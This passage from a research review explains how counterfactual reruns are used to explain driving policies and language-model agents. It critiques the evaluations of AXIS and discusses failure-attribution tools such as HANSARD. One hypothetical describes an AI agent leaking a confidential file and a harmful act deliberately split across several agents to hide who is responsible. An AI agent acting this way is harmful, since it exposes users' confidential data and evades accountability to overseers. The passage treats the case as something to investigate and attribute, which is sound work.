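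For the prediction tasks, the judge also made predictions without an explanation. It got the destination right 56% of the time and the next manoeuvre right 53% of the time, far above the 25% expected from guessing, because it could read the record of the scene. GPT-4.1's explanations with AXIS raised both figures to 73%, while DeepSeek-R1's left the judge slightly worse off than no explanation. With Llama's explanations, the judge's accuracy on manoeuvres rose from 27% without AXIS to 64% with it, mostly because the explanations without AXIS had misled the judge.

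A language model rated these explanations, and no people did. It often gave low preference scores because an explanation left out exact times and distances, which Gyevnár and colleagues suspect people would not want. They plan a study with human participants. The 2026 version reports the same main improvements and still uses a language model as the judge.

At least one of the reference descriptions was also wrong. In the first scenario, the car moves to the right lane to prepare for a right turn, but the description given to the judge says that it "changed lanes left". The team also used correctness scores on three of the ten scenarios to choose what information to put in the prompts, and then included those three in the final test.

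The 2025 tests lacked two comparisons that would have made their results much easier to interpret. The first is with a language model that gets several rounds to improve its answer but no simulator, which would show whether the reruns helped or only the extra attempts did. The second is with existing explanation methods such as SHAP, saliency maps and CEMA. CEMA had already been used to explain the same driving software. The results therefore suggest that simulation may help a language model explain an agent, but they do not show that simulation explains agents better than feature attribution.

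### What a rerun requires

Simulation-based explanation needs a simulator that behaves like the real environment and a policy that can run again under changed conditions. Both were available in the driving tests because the original behaviour had also taken place in a simulator. On a real road, the simulator would have to model how other drivers respond. If simulated drivers always braked for a merging car but real drivers did so only half the time, a "whatif" query about merging early would report that it was safe, which would be true only in the simulation.

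*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) observes that researchers have so far applied counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning only in simplified settings, such as Atari games and grid worlds. CEMA and AXIS use a two-dimensional driving simulator, which is more complex than a grid world but still far simpler than real traffic.

Where no simulator exists, a substitute can be learned from data. *MACIE* (2025) describes a method for groups of agents in which one agent's actions are replaced and a learned causal model estimates how the others would have responded. The model's errors then carry over into the explanation, as they do with conditional Shapley values.

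Another problem is that if a policy or an environment is partly random, the car may behave differently on a rerun even when nothing has changed. Suppose it changes lanes in 7 out of 10 unchanged reruns and in 6 out of 10 reruns without vehicle 1. Vehicle 1 then made little difference, but a single rerun without it in which the car happened to stay in its lane would suggest that vehicle 1 was the cause. CEMA deals with this by simulating many futures. AXIS runs one simulation for each query, so its answers are more exposed to chance.

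Removing one cause at a time can also miss causes when any one of them is enough to produce the decision. If a second slow vehicle is right behind vehicle 1, removing either one alone will not change the car's decision. Occlusion has the same weakness. Testing the vehicles in combination solves this but takes many more reruns.

Even a perfect simulator would not show how the policy's network reached its decision. If the car stays in its lane when vehicle 1 is removed, its decision depended on vehicle 1, but the network might have responded to the vehicle's speed, distance or position in the lane. Gyevnár and colleagues describe AXIS as a post-hoc method, and in the 2026 version they call its results "action explanations", which complement lower-level explanations such as saliency maps. A passenger probably wants an action explanation, while a developer who has to fix the network may need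 both kinds and can use "whatif" queries to test what a saliency map suggests.

### Rerunning language-model agents

Much of the newer work applies reruns to agents built on language models, which carry out tasks in many steps by reasoning, searching and using other software. When such an agent fails, its developers want to know which step was responsible. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes a family of methods that delete or replace one step e, rerun everything after it, and measure the change in how well the task went:

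ΔU(e) = U(original run) − U(run without e)

*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step in a failed run and checks whether the run then succeeds. It then looks for the smallest correction that works, which gives developers a wrong step paired with a right one to use for training. Sometimes it predicts the outcome instead of rerunning the task. This takes less computation, but the explanation then depends on the prediction being right.

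*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles randomness by having the agent choose a step again under the same policy and measuring how the range of outcomes shifts. It also uses Shapley values to divide responsibility among steps that interact. The players are steps in a run instead of features of an input, and the value of a coalition comes from rerunning the agent. Credit sharing and simulation can therefore be combined, but the number of coalitions grows as quickly with steps as it does with features. The paper tests the method on artificial cases with known answers, which is a sensible start but does not show how well it works on real failures.

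An agent that caused a failure can appear to have had no effect if another agent would have acted in its place. Suppose one AI agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person, and a second agent would have sent it if the first had not. Removing the first agent does not prevent the leak, so its measured effect is zero. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating failures in groups of AI agents, adds a second measurement that keeps chosen events as they were in the original run. If the second agent is kept inactive, as it was in that run, removing the first agent prevents the leak and its effect is 1. HANSARD also measures the effect of removing several agents together, which matters if someone has deliberately spread a harmful act over many agents so that no single one appears responsible.

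Users may want to know whether they should have asked an agent for something else. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) considers a language-model agent that turns a person's instructions into settings for a network. The agent's part is fairly easy to replay, because its operator can usually run the language model again with different instructions. According to the paper, the environment's response is harder to obtain and requires a simulator. The same is true of agents that send emails or make payments, since nobody can repeat those actions just to see what would have happened.

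Reruns are simplest when only a language model's prompt has to change. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in language models and explains it by editing the prompt and checking whether the behaviour changes. The experiments also tested tools that interpret a model's internal activations. AI agents with the tools predicted the results of the edits no better than agents that had only read the transcript, so for these behaviours, running the edited prompt provided information that the tools did not.
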